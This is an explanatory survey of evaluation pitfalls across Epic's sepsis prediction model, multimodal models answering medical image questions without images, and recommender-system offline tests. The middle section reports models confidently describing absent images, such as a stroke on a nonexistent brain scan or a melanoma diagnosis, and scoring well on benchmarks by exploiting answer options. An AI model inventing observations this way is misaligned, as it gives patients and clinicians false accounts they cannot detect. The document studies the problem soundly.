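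Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic reported. They found similar shortfalls for Epic's models of readmission and end-of-life care, but its general deterioration score performed about as Epic had reported. The sepsis results behind the average vary a lot. Two of the three studies are the Michigan ones, which cover overlapping periods, so the pooled data must count many of the same stays twice.

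The individual results from the third study's nine hospitals are more informative than the average. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at two where between 4% and 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis is harder to pick out when many patients are already very ill, which is another example of the spectrum effect.

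A sudden change in a hospital's mix of patients can alter the number of alerts even if the model ranks patients as well as before. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups. A likely reason is that COVID-19 causes fever, rapid breathing and other signs that raise a sepsis score, so more patients cross a fixed threshold. AUROC would not show this difference in alerts because it depends only on the order of the scores.

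### What changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. Instead of billing codes, Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past records, and Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for this. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

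Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it locally.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
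| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Version 2 is a large improvement. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and scored lower at every site, between 0.65 and 0.84. But 0.84 is still far above the 0.63 from the first Michigan test, so part of the difference between the old and new studies comes from the hospitals and the definition of sepsis.

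Excluding scores after the clinicians' first order lowers performance by only one to three points. When version 2 correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

At least three in four alerts were still false at most of these sites, and the same score did not mean the same thing at every site. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would catch more than 60% of its cases but get many more false alarms. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would miss well over 40% of its cases.

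Clinicians' decisions also affect the test. A patient counts as having sepsis under this definition only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model flagged a septic patient whom nobody treated, the study would record a false alarm. The alerts were also live, so an alert could prompt the orders that made the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues consider this a small problem because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

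They also left out patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, because Epic advises against relying on scores calculated before that test. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The number of patients who get a usable early warning therefore depends partly on how quickly each hospital runs its blood tests.

### Three definitions of sepsis

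In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of live alerts by running version 2 silently. They used 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the northeastern United States, and trained the model on the health system's earlier records. They then scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

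| Definition | Main use | Visits that count as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

All three rows use the same model and patients, so a hospital that compares two published AUROCs may only be comparing two definitions.

Dutta and colleagues report that, unlike version 1, the model lost no significant accuracy when they counted only scores from before treatment. This is weaker evidence under Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, because they dated both from the earliest qualifying event, which could be the culture or the antibiotics. The ordinary test therefore already stopped at about the time of those orders, so there were few later scores to exclude. SEP-1 does not depend on treatment in this way, and the AUROC did fall slightly under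 that definition.

Lactate orders are not used to set the time of onset under Sepsis-3. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, improved, so the restriction probably also changed the mix of patients. The drop is hard to interpret, but it is too large to support the view that version 2's performance does not depend on clinicians' actions. Dutta and colleagues list medication and procedures among its inputs, so information about treatment can still affect the score.

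A larger part of the 0.89 comes from mixing different kinds of visit. About two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, compared with 10% of those admitted from the emergency department. Based on the study's counts, ranking patients by type of visit alone would give an AUROC of 0.84. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the model's AUROC was 0.75.

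Nobody could use that ranking when patients arrive, because the hospital decides whom to admit only after examining them. The model does not receive that decision as an input, and identifying who is well enough to go home takes some skill. But doctors already make that judgement, and staff who want to predict which patients on a ward will develop sepsis should expect performance closer to 0.75. The same effect probably helps to explain the high scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less.

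### One stay or one alert

A patient in hospital for a week receives hundreds of scores. Most studies use only the highest, although staff have to deal with alerts as they come. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5% when each stay was judged by its highest score. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one, when the researchers checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours.

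Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for predictions over the same eight hours. Local training probably accounts for some of the difference, but the evaluation method may also contribute. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they always compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. If a test pools scores from all hours, a model can score higher by ranking new arrivals above patients who have been there for days, which requires only the time since admission.

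Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. In a simulation, an eight-hour silence reduced the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppress the alerts that would have come at the right time.

### Whether a model should use the orders

Lasko and colleagues doubt that removing every trace of care from the data would work, because local practice affects nearly everything in a record, and a model trained without those traces might have little left to learn from. They also point out that human experts use such information, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why.

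Whether a sepsis model should use doctors' orders depends on what the prediction is for. The orders improve forecasts of how many intensive care beds a hospital will need tomorrow, so a manager planning for those beds should welcome a model that uses them. An early warning is meant to tell doctors something they don't know, so a model used for that purpose should get credit only for what it adds to what they already suspect.

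Lasko and colleagues propose splitting the model in two. A process model, retrained at each hospital, would infer the patient's underlying condition from the local record. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, would predict from that condition. They know of no full implementation, but cite a system for diagnosing eye disease that came close to this design. Its error rate was 5.5% on images from its original scanner and 46% on images from another type of scanner. After its developers retrained only the part that maps the layers of the retina, the error on the new scanner fell to 3%. The method worked because the developers knew which layers to look for, and sepsis has no intermediate representation as clear as a map of the retina.

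Retraining the whole model locally, as Epic now recommends, is simpler. It fits the model to a hospital's current ordering habits, but those habits can change with a new guideline or quality measure.

### Do patients benefit?

An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could still help, for instance by prompting a nurse to start antibiotics sooner. Judging whether it does requires data on patient outcomes, and the evidence for Epic's model is limited. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%, but they warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. They add that staff who are looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients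 survive.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies of sepsis alerts. It covers alert systems in general, many of which work differently from Epic's.

The most favourable result for Epic comes from *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint about one health system. After clinicians could see the model's scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% expected without it. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected. The expected figures came from models trained on earlier patients, so they are reliable only if nothing else about the hospital or its patients had changed.

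The size of the effect makes that doubtful. Deaths from all causes were a third lower than expected, and sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. To account for the whole difference, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis.

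## Multimodal models that answer medical image questions without the image

Just as a sepsis model can use a doctor's orders as evidence of what the doctor suspects, a person taking an exam can infer from a question's wording what the examiner has in mind. The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" reveals that there is a fracture, and a list of possible answers narrows the possibilities further, before anyone looks at the image. The contextual prior here comes from the text of the question and the format of the test.

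Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can answer many image questions using this prior, and they often write as if they had seen the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers call the invented image a *mirage* and use *mirage reasoning* for an answer based on it.

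Their *mirage rate* is the share of answers that neither mention the missing image nor express uncertainty, as judged by GPT-5. It therefore counts any confident answer, even one with little visual detail. The rate also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as tests of these models commonly do, most models had rates of 90 to 100%.

### How much of a score survives without the images

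A model can invent a picture and still choose the right answer. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with and without the images. They define the *mirage score* as a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% across individual benchmarks and was towards the top of that range for the three medical ones.

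These percentages are easy to overinterpret because the ratio does not subtract the accuracy expected from random guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that gets 70% of such questions right with the images, and 50% right by guessing at random without them, has a mirage score of 71% even though it has learned nothing from the text.

The other two medical benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine), offer five answers per question, so guessing scores 20%. For three models, Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to calculate how much of the margin above 20% each model kept without the images.

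| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Margin above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
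| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Two of the models keep more than half of their margin without the images. Gemini 3 Pro depends on the images much more. Its counts on these two benchmarks contradict the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy added by images for every model on every benchmark.

Tests in pathology show similar accuracy. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (July 2026) reports that without any slides, GPT-5.4 averaged 46.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.5% across existing pathology benchmarks, far above chance. It adds that these results do not mean the images are useless.

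The most extreme result comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, the largest set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, the model beat the leading multimodal systems, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters, and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the official ones.

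The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence of medical skill, because the model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not seen them. But it does reveal a serious flaw in the benchmark. The model answered without the images, so a lower score than this model's on ReXVQA does not show that a system can read X-rays.

Training may even favour models that ignore the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) hypothesises that ignoring it works as a shortcut. If the question alone predicts the answer almost as well as the question and image together, training does little to favour a model that uses the image. The training data also never contain a missing or mismatched image, so the model gets no practice in reporting one.

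### Where the clues are

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft had already stress-tested six models to try to find out what they were using instead of the images. Nature Medicine published the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

The main tests used 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, while random guessing would get 20%. The researchers then altered the options.

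| Change to the options | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced by ones from other questions | 20.0% | 90.9% |

In the last row, irrelevant options make the question easier when the image is included, but without the image GPT-5 falls to exactly the level of chance. If it had been reasoning from the text about the patient, it should have found the right diagnosis easier to pick out among four irrelevant ones. So most of its success without images must have come from the particular set of options. Gu and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or had learned which answers tend to go with which alternatives.

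When the image was missing, "Unknown" was the appropriate answer, but the models mostly seem to have eliminated it as a wrong one. Eliminating one of five options raises the accuracy of random guessing from 20% to 25%, an increase about the size of GPT-5's gain.

Unlike the other five models, GPT-4o, an older model, usually refused to answer without the images, so it scored 3.4%, by far the lowest result. Refusing was arguably the best behaviour of the six, but a benchmark that counts only right answers gives no credit for asking for the missing image.

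In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a different option, making a formerly wrong answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They interpret this as brittle reliance on learned pairings between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so the 52% score also shows that GPT-5 often followed the new image. The researchers acknowledge that some of the drop may have come from new images that were harder to interpret.

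### Why models do worse when told to guess

Benchmark developers have long known that some questions can be answered without the image. They commonly tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and remove or rewrite the questions it gets right. MicroVQA used this approach to remove clues in the wording, but GPT-5.1 still gets 44% of the questions right without an image.

Asadi and colleagues think that telling a model to guess lowers its accuracy when the images are missing. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice without images. The first time, they didn't mention that the images were missing. The second time, they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give its reason. Accuracy was lower with the added instruction on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the instruction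 in 23 subjects, worse in five and the same in two.

Their explanation is that the model works in two ways. When it treats the question as a guess, it reasons cautiously from clues it can name, such as which diagnosis is most common. When it treats an image as present, it describes one from which an answer would follow, drawing on patterns from training that it would not mention as reasons. Consistent with this explanation, naming the benchmark in the prompt was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

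The researchers inferred all of this from scores and did not examine the model's internal workings. The added sentence also changes the prompt in other ways, such as asking for a reason, so the wording could account for some of the decline. Either way, a screening test that asks a model to guess misses some of the questions it can answer without the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) instead leaves images out of Polish medical examination questions without telling the models.

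### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on a benchmark that already exists.

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without the images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
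4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They applied it to three models, without the optional step. About three-quarters of each benchmark disappeared.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
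| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Much of this shrinkage would happen even if every question in the benchmark required the image. If three models without the image guessed independently among five options, the chance that all three would get a question wrong is 0.8³, or 51%, so B-Clean would remove 49% of the questions by luck alone. Adding more models to the comparison would remove more.

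The new accuracies are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that the procedure keeps only questions the model answered incorrectly from the text alone. If it tends to repeat those answers when given the images, it will score below chance on these questions. This supports the suspicion that the text influences its answers, but it makes 15.4% a poor estimate of how well the model interprets microscope images in general.

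Asadi and colleagues say that the scores are relative and apply only to the models in the comparison. The models' ranking changed little. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while the other two models swapped places on two of them, by about ten questions on one and five on the other. B-Clean is useful for showing that a benchmark's headline score mixes two abilities, but it is less good at measuring either of them.

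### When an upload fails

In real use, an image can go missing because the upload failed, the user forgot to attach it or a program lost it on the way. To see what a patient might then be told, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image they had not attached and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including moles, brain scans and electrocardiograms.

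"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases combined were considerably more common. Many were serious, including melanoma, carcinoma, and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. In a separate example, the same model reported a large stroke on the left side of a nonexistent brain scan.

The prompt stated that there was one attachment, as it might when software indicates that an image is attached but fails to deliver it. This makes mirages more likely. The companies' own chat apps noticed missing images more often than the same models did when programs called them directly, but mentioning an attachment removed much of that protection. The results therefore apply best to automated systems, such as a clinic's app that sends a patient's photo to a model and passes the model's answer to another program. If the photo never reaches the model,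 the second program still receives an ordinary-looking report and has no way to detect the error.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that the invented findings tend to be dramatic because pictures get into training collections for being noteworthy. A model that assumes a typical training picture when the image is missing therefore has a prior that reflects the images people publish, not the photos its users take. Most people who photograph a mole do not have melanoma. Invented normal findings could also cause harm. When asked about a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a formal report that found no acute abnormality, which could persuade someone to put off seeing a doctor.

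A separate check can catch many of these answers before they reach anyone. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested 14 models on questions with missing, blank or unrelated images, and found mirage rates of 57 to 75%. Adding a set of detectors that decides whether the model should answer cut these rates to between 6 and 7%. Images of the right kind with the wrong content, such as another patient's chest X-ray, are the hardest to catch because they look like valid attachments.

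### Case histories and flawed benchmarks

A doctor can legitimately recognise a disease from the patient's history without the scan, and a model that uses the history well also deserves credit. On 1,141 questions from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5 scored 83% without the images and 87% with them. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmark for Gu and colleagues judged that most of it could be solved from the text, so the high score without images is not suspicious. But the 87% does not prove that GPT-5 can read medical images.

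This defence does not cover the other results. Clinicians chose the 175 journal questions because the text did not reveal the answers, and a case history cannot explain why GPT-5's advantage disappeared when the wrong options changed. Asadi and colleagues add that a well-grounded model should ask for a missing image however informative the text is. Relying on the history can also cause errors when the history is misleading. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Buckley and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on published cases fell steeply after the researchers added a misleading description of the patient.

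*科研与技术前沿模型架构* (2026), a Chinese-language blog post, argues that the real fault lies in benchmarks that let a model reach the right answer from text alone. This is largely correct for the mirage score, since answering correctly is not a fault in the model and better questions would lower the score. Asadi and colleagues themselves say that models do use images and that not all high scores are invalid. However, flaws in a benchmark do not explain why a model would describe a stroke on a scan it never received.

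It is harder to tell how often a model ignores an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer alone cannot reveal this, so researchers have to compare it with the model's answer without the image. Even if the two answers match, the model may have used the image, because the text and the image can both point to the same diagnosis.

### Tests of models from late 2026

Asadi and colleagues and Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do better in at least one respect. In November 2026, Gurram and colleagues reported tests of nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. When they replaced medical images with a plain grey rectangle, no model reported a finding in any of 183 cases. Every model asked for a better image, which the instructions explicitly allowed.

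That option may matter a great deal. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory science and gave them to 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with a prompt requesting an answer. Only 9.2% of responses noted the missing evidence and gave no answer, though the rate varied widely between models. Average accuracy fell by 14.5 points, from about 36% to about 21%. These questions are not medical, and a missing image differs slightly from a grey one, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that current models can detect a missing image but often don't report it if the prompt pushes for an answer.

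Gurram and colleagues also tested removing only the lesion instead of the whole image. They took 219 images that showed a lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel or a tumour in the brain, and used software to paint over it with plausible tissue. As a control, they painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion visible. A model that relies on the lesion should stop reporting it in the first version and still report it in the second.

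| Image shown | Result across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Lesion present (original or control edit) | 83–89% answered correctly |
| Lesion painted over | 41–62% still reported it |
| Different image, never had a lesion | 9–31% reported one |
| Plain grey | 0% reported one |

The *evidence sensitivity gap* is the share of painted-over images on which the model stops reporting the lesion, minus the same share for the control edits. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the lesion. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

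The grey images produced no findings, so the question alone cannot account for these reports. They must also depend partly on the background left in the picture. The wording of the question seems to matter as well. Models reported 27% of the erased polyps when asked about a polyp and 52% when asked about any abnormality, though the two groups contained different images.

Some of the lesions the models reported may still have been visible after editing. Two specialists examined 36 of the painted-over images without knowing which ones had been edited, and still saw the lesion in 16 of them. In the 20 images they judged clear, the nine models reported the lesion 43% of the time. The sample is small, and more radiologists are still reading the images, but the effect is too large to be entirely due to poor erasing. Telling three of the models to be cautious, or giving them more time to reason,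 did not eliminate the effect.

Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model on edited images. The model reported only 10% of the erased lesions and found nearly as many real ones as the commercial models did. But on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than before the training. A version also trained on unedited frames did much better on pairs from a hospital whose images weren't in its training data. Its gap there was 0.61, ahead of two of the three commercial models in that comparison.

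## Recommenders scored on choices that an earlier recommender shaped

A recommender chooses which films, songs or products to show each user of a website or app. Unlike the medical benchmarks in the previous section, tests of recommenders have no answer key, because nobody knows what users would have thought of the thousands of items they never saw. Developers rely instead on a log of past clicks, ratings and viewing times. Many of the users in such a log were choosing from items an earlier recommender had shown them. That earlier recommender is part of the context, and a new one can score well by recommending similar items.

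### How an offline test works

The developer hides some of each user's clicks, trains the new recommender on the rest of the log, and has it rank the items the user might want next. The score depends on how many hidden items appear near the top. Recall@20, for example, is the share of hidden items that the recommender ranks in its top 20. NDCG, another common measure, weights hidden items more heavily the higher they appear on the list.

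Researchers call this test *offline* because no user sees the new recommendations. The alternative is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns live users to the old or the new system and compares how the two groups behave. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, describes A/B tests as more realistic but mostly unavailable to academics, which is one reason most published research relies on offline tests.

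An offline test usually treats every item without a click as a wrong answer, but a user who didn't click on a film may never have seen it. Because of this *exposure bias*, a new recommender gets no credit for finding a film that the user would have loved but the old recommender never displayed. *Position bias* arises because people click more on items near the top of a list, whether or not they like them more. *Popularity bias* arises when a recommender favours items that already have many clicks, so those items collect even more.

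### Two recommenders that swap places

Suppose popular items make up 90% of the hidden clicks and niche items 10%. Recommender A correctly predicts 80% of the clicks on popular items and 20% of those on niche items. Recommender B correctly predicts 60% of each.

On the log, A scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and B scores 60%. If both kinds of item counted equally, A would score 50% and B would still score 60%.

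Which result to believe depends on why popular items dominate the log. If users want them nine times as often as niche items, whatever the website displays, the log is a fair sample and A is better. If users would like both kinds equally often, but the old system displayed the popular ones nine times as often, B is better and A leads only because it resembles the old system. Both cases produce the same clicks, so a developer can't tell which one is true without knowing what the old system displayed.

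### Weighting each click by its chance of being in the log

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) corrects for uneven exposure by weighting each logged click by the inverse of the item's *propensity*, the probability that the recommender showed the item to that user. If that probability was one in ten, the click gets a weight of ten, because about ten clicks would have happened for each one logged if everybody had seen the item.

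Write N for the number of user-item pairs, s for a new recommender's score on a pair, and p for the pair's propensity:

true score = (1/N) × sum of s over all pairs

IPS estimate = (1/N) × sum of s/p over the logged pairs

A pair that contributes s to the true score enters the log with probability p and, when it does, contributes s/p to the estimate. Its average contribution to the estimate is therefore p × s/p = s. This holds for every pair, so the estimate is right on average.

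In the example, suppose there are 2,000 cases in which a user would click on an item if shown it, 1,000 with popular items and 1,000 with niche ones. The old system showed the item in 90% of the popular cases and 10% of the niche cases, which produces the log described above.

| | Logged clicks | Weight | A predicts | A, weighted | B predicts | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 900 | 1/0.9 | 720 | 800 | 540 | 600 |
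| Niche | 100 | 1/0.1 | 20 | 200 | 60 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 740 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |

Dividing the weighted totals by 2,000 gives 50% for A and 60% for B, the scores they would have had if users had seen everything.

### When the weights fail

IPS has high variance, meaning that its estimate can be far off in any one log even if it is right on average. Suppose the old system showed niche items in only one case in a thousand. The log would then contain about one niche click, with a weight of 1,000. There is a 37% chance that it would contain none. In that case, A would score about 40% and B about 30%, so A would lead again. If one niche click appeared, any recommender that predicted it would gain 50 percentage points from that click alone.

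A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which usually makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias. Another is to treat very small propensities as larger than they are, which limits the weight of any single click but partly brings back the bias the method was meant to remove.

Weighting can't correct for an item whose propensity is zero. If the old system never displayed an item, there are no clicks to weight, and the item's share of the true score is missing. This is common, because a recommender that always displays its highest-scoring items gives every other item a propensity of zero. To avoid this, a company has to build some randomness into what it displays.

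The company also has to record the probabilities. If it doesn't, researchers must estimate them, and errors in the estimates can change the result. In the example, the true propensity of niche items is 0.1. If a researcher estimated it at anything above 0.2 and estimated the propensity of popular items correctly, A would get the higher score.

### What the correction achieved in tests

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method to recommender evaluation from the study of medical treatments, where doctors also choose who gets what. They needed data with every answer known to check the method, so they took 100,000 real film ratings, filled in the missing ones with a model, and then revealed about 5% of the completed table. They made a five-star rating 64 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating, to imitate real data, in which people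 mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

They then scored several sets of deliberately flawed predictions. One set changed some one-star ratings to five stars, and another changed the same number of four-star ratings to five stars. The first error is four times as large, but it affects one-star ratings, which the log rarely contains.

| Predictions | True average error (stars) | Error on the revealed ratings | IPS estimate |
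|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star films rated five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some four-star films rated five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The ordinary test made the worse predictions look about sixteen times as accurate as the better ones. IPS recovered the true errors almost exactly, but the researchers had set the propensities themselves and so knew them. When they estimated the propensities, IPS never did worse than the ordinary test, and for one measure of error it could do better than with the true propensities.

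They also used the weights to train a recommender on real data. Yahoo! R3 is a collection of song ratings in which 15,400 users rated songs they had chosen themselves, and 5,400 of those users also rated ten songs picked at random. On the random songs, training with the weights reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. On a smaller collection about shopping for coats, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The gain on songs was larger partly because the researchers used 5% of the random song ratings to estimate the propensities, and most companies' logs contain no random ratings.

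*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) reports a real case much like the example of A and B. It compares two standard recommenders, BPR and WMF, on MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings, and divides the test ratings by how often the original system had probably shown each film.

| Test ratings | BPR (NDCG) | WMF (NDCG) |
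|---|---|---|
| All | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| The 99% with lower exposure | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| The 1% with the highest exposure | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| All, weighted by IPS | 0.207 | 0.204 |

BPR wins overall because of 1% of the ratings, which seem to be for four films. IPS did not reverse the order here. Jadidinejad and colleagues argue that propensities estimated without random data are too noisy to apply to each rating. They instead score each exposure group separately and average the scores, weighted by group size, which puts WMF ahead, 0.351 to 0.344.

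MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen items, so nobody can confirm that WMF is better for its users. Yahoo! R3 and the coat data do have such ratings. On those two datasets, the researchers ranked 104 versions of various recommenders by each method and compared the results with the ranking on random items. Averaging by group gave a rank correlation 14% higher than the ordinary test for the songs and 40% higher for the coats.

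### Data from users who saw nearly everything

Ratings of randomly chosen items are scarce because users don't enjoy random recommendations. But Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, has released two large datasets in which it overrode its own recommender.

| Collection | How users came to see the items | Users | Items | Share of user-item pairs observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3, random part | Yahoo! asked them to rate ten random songs | 5,400 | 1,000 | 1% |
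| KuaiRand, random part | Kuaishou slipped random videos into their feeds | 27,285 | 7,583 | 0.6% |
| KuaiRec, small matrix | Kuaishou showed them nearly every video | 1,411 | 3,327 | 99.6% |

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Kuaishou app occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one, without telling users. This happened 1,186,059 times over about two weeks, or about 43 times for each user in the collection. Since chance alone decided which of the 7,583 videos appeared, a test on these views doesn't favour recommenders that resemble Kuaishou's own. However, each user saw only a tiny fraction of the videos, so the results can be noisy.

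*KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids that problem by recording how a set of users responded to almost every video in a set. The researchers chose users who had already seen many of the videos, then had the app insert the rest into their feeds over 15 days. The few remaining gaps come from users who had blocked certain authors. The researchers could then hide some of the responses in different ways and see how the scores changed.

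The researchers compared eight recommenders that can ask users questions before suggesting videos. One ignored users' tastes and always suggested the most popular videos remaining. It did well when the test contained only a small, mostly popular part of the table, but its score fell as the researchers added the rest. This recommender is close to a predictor that has the context without the evidence, so its high score on the popular part measures how much any recommender could gain there from popularity alone.

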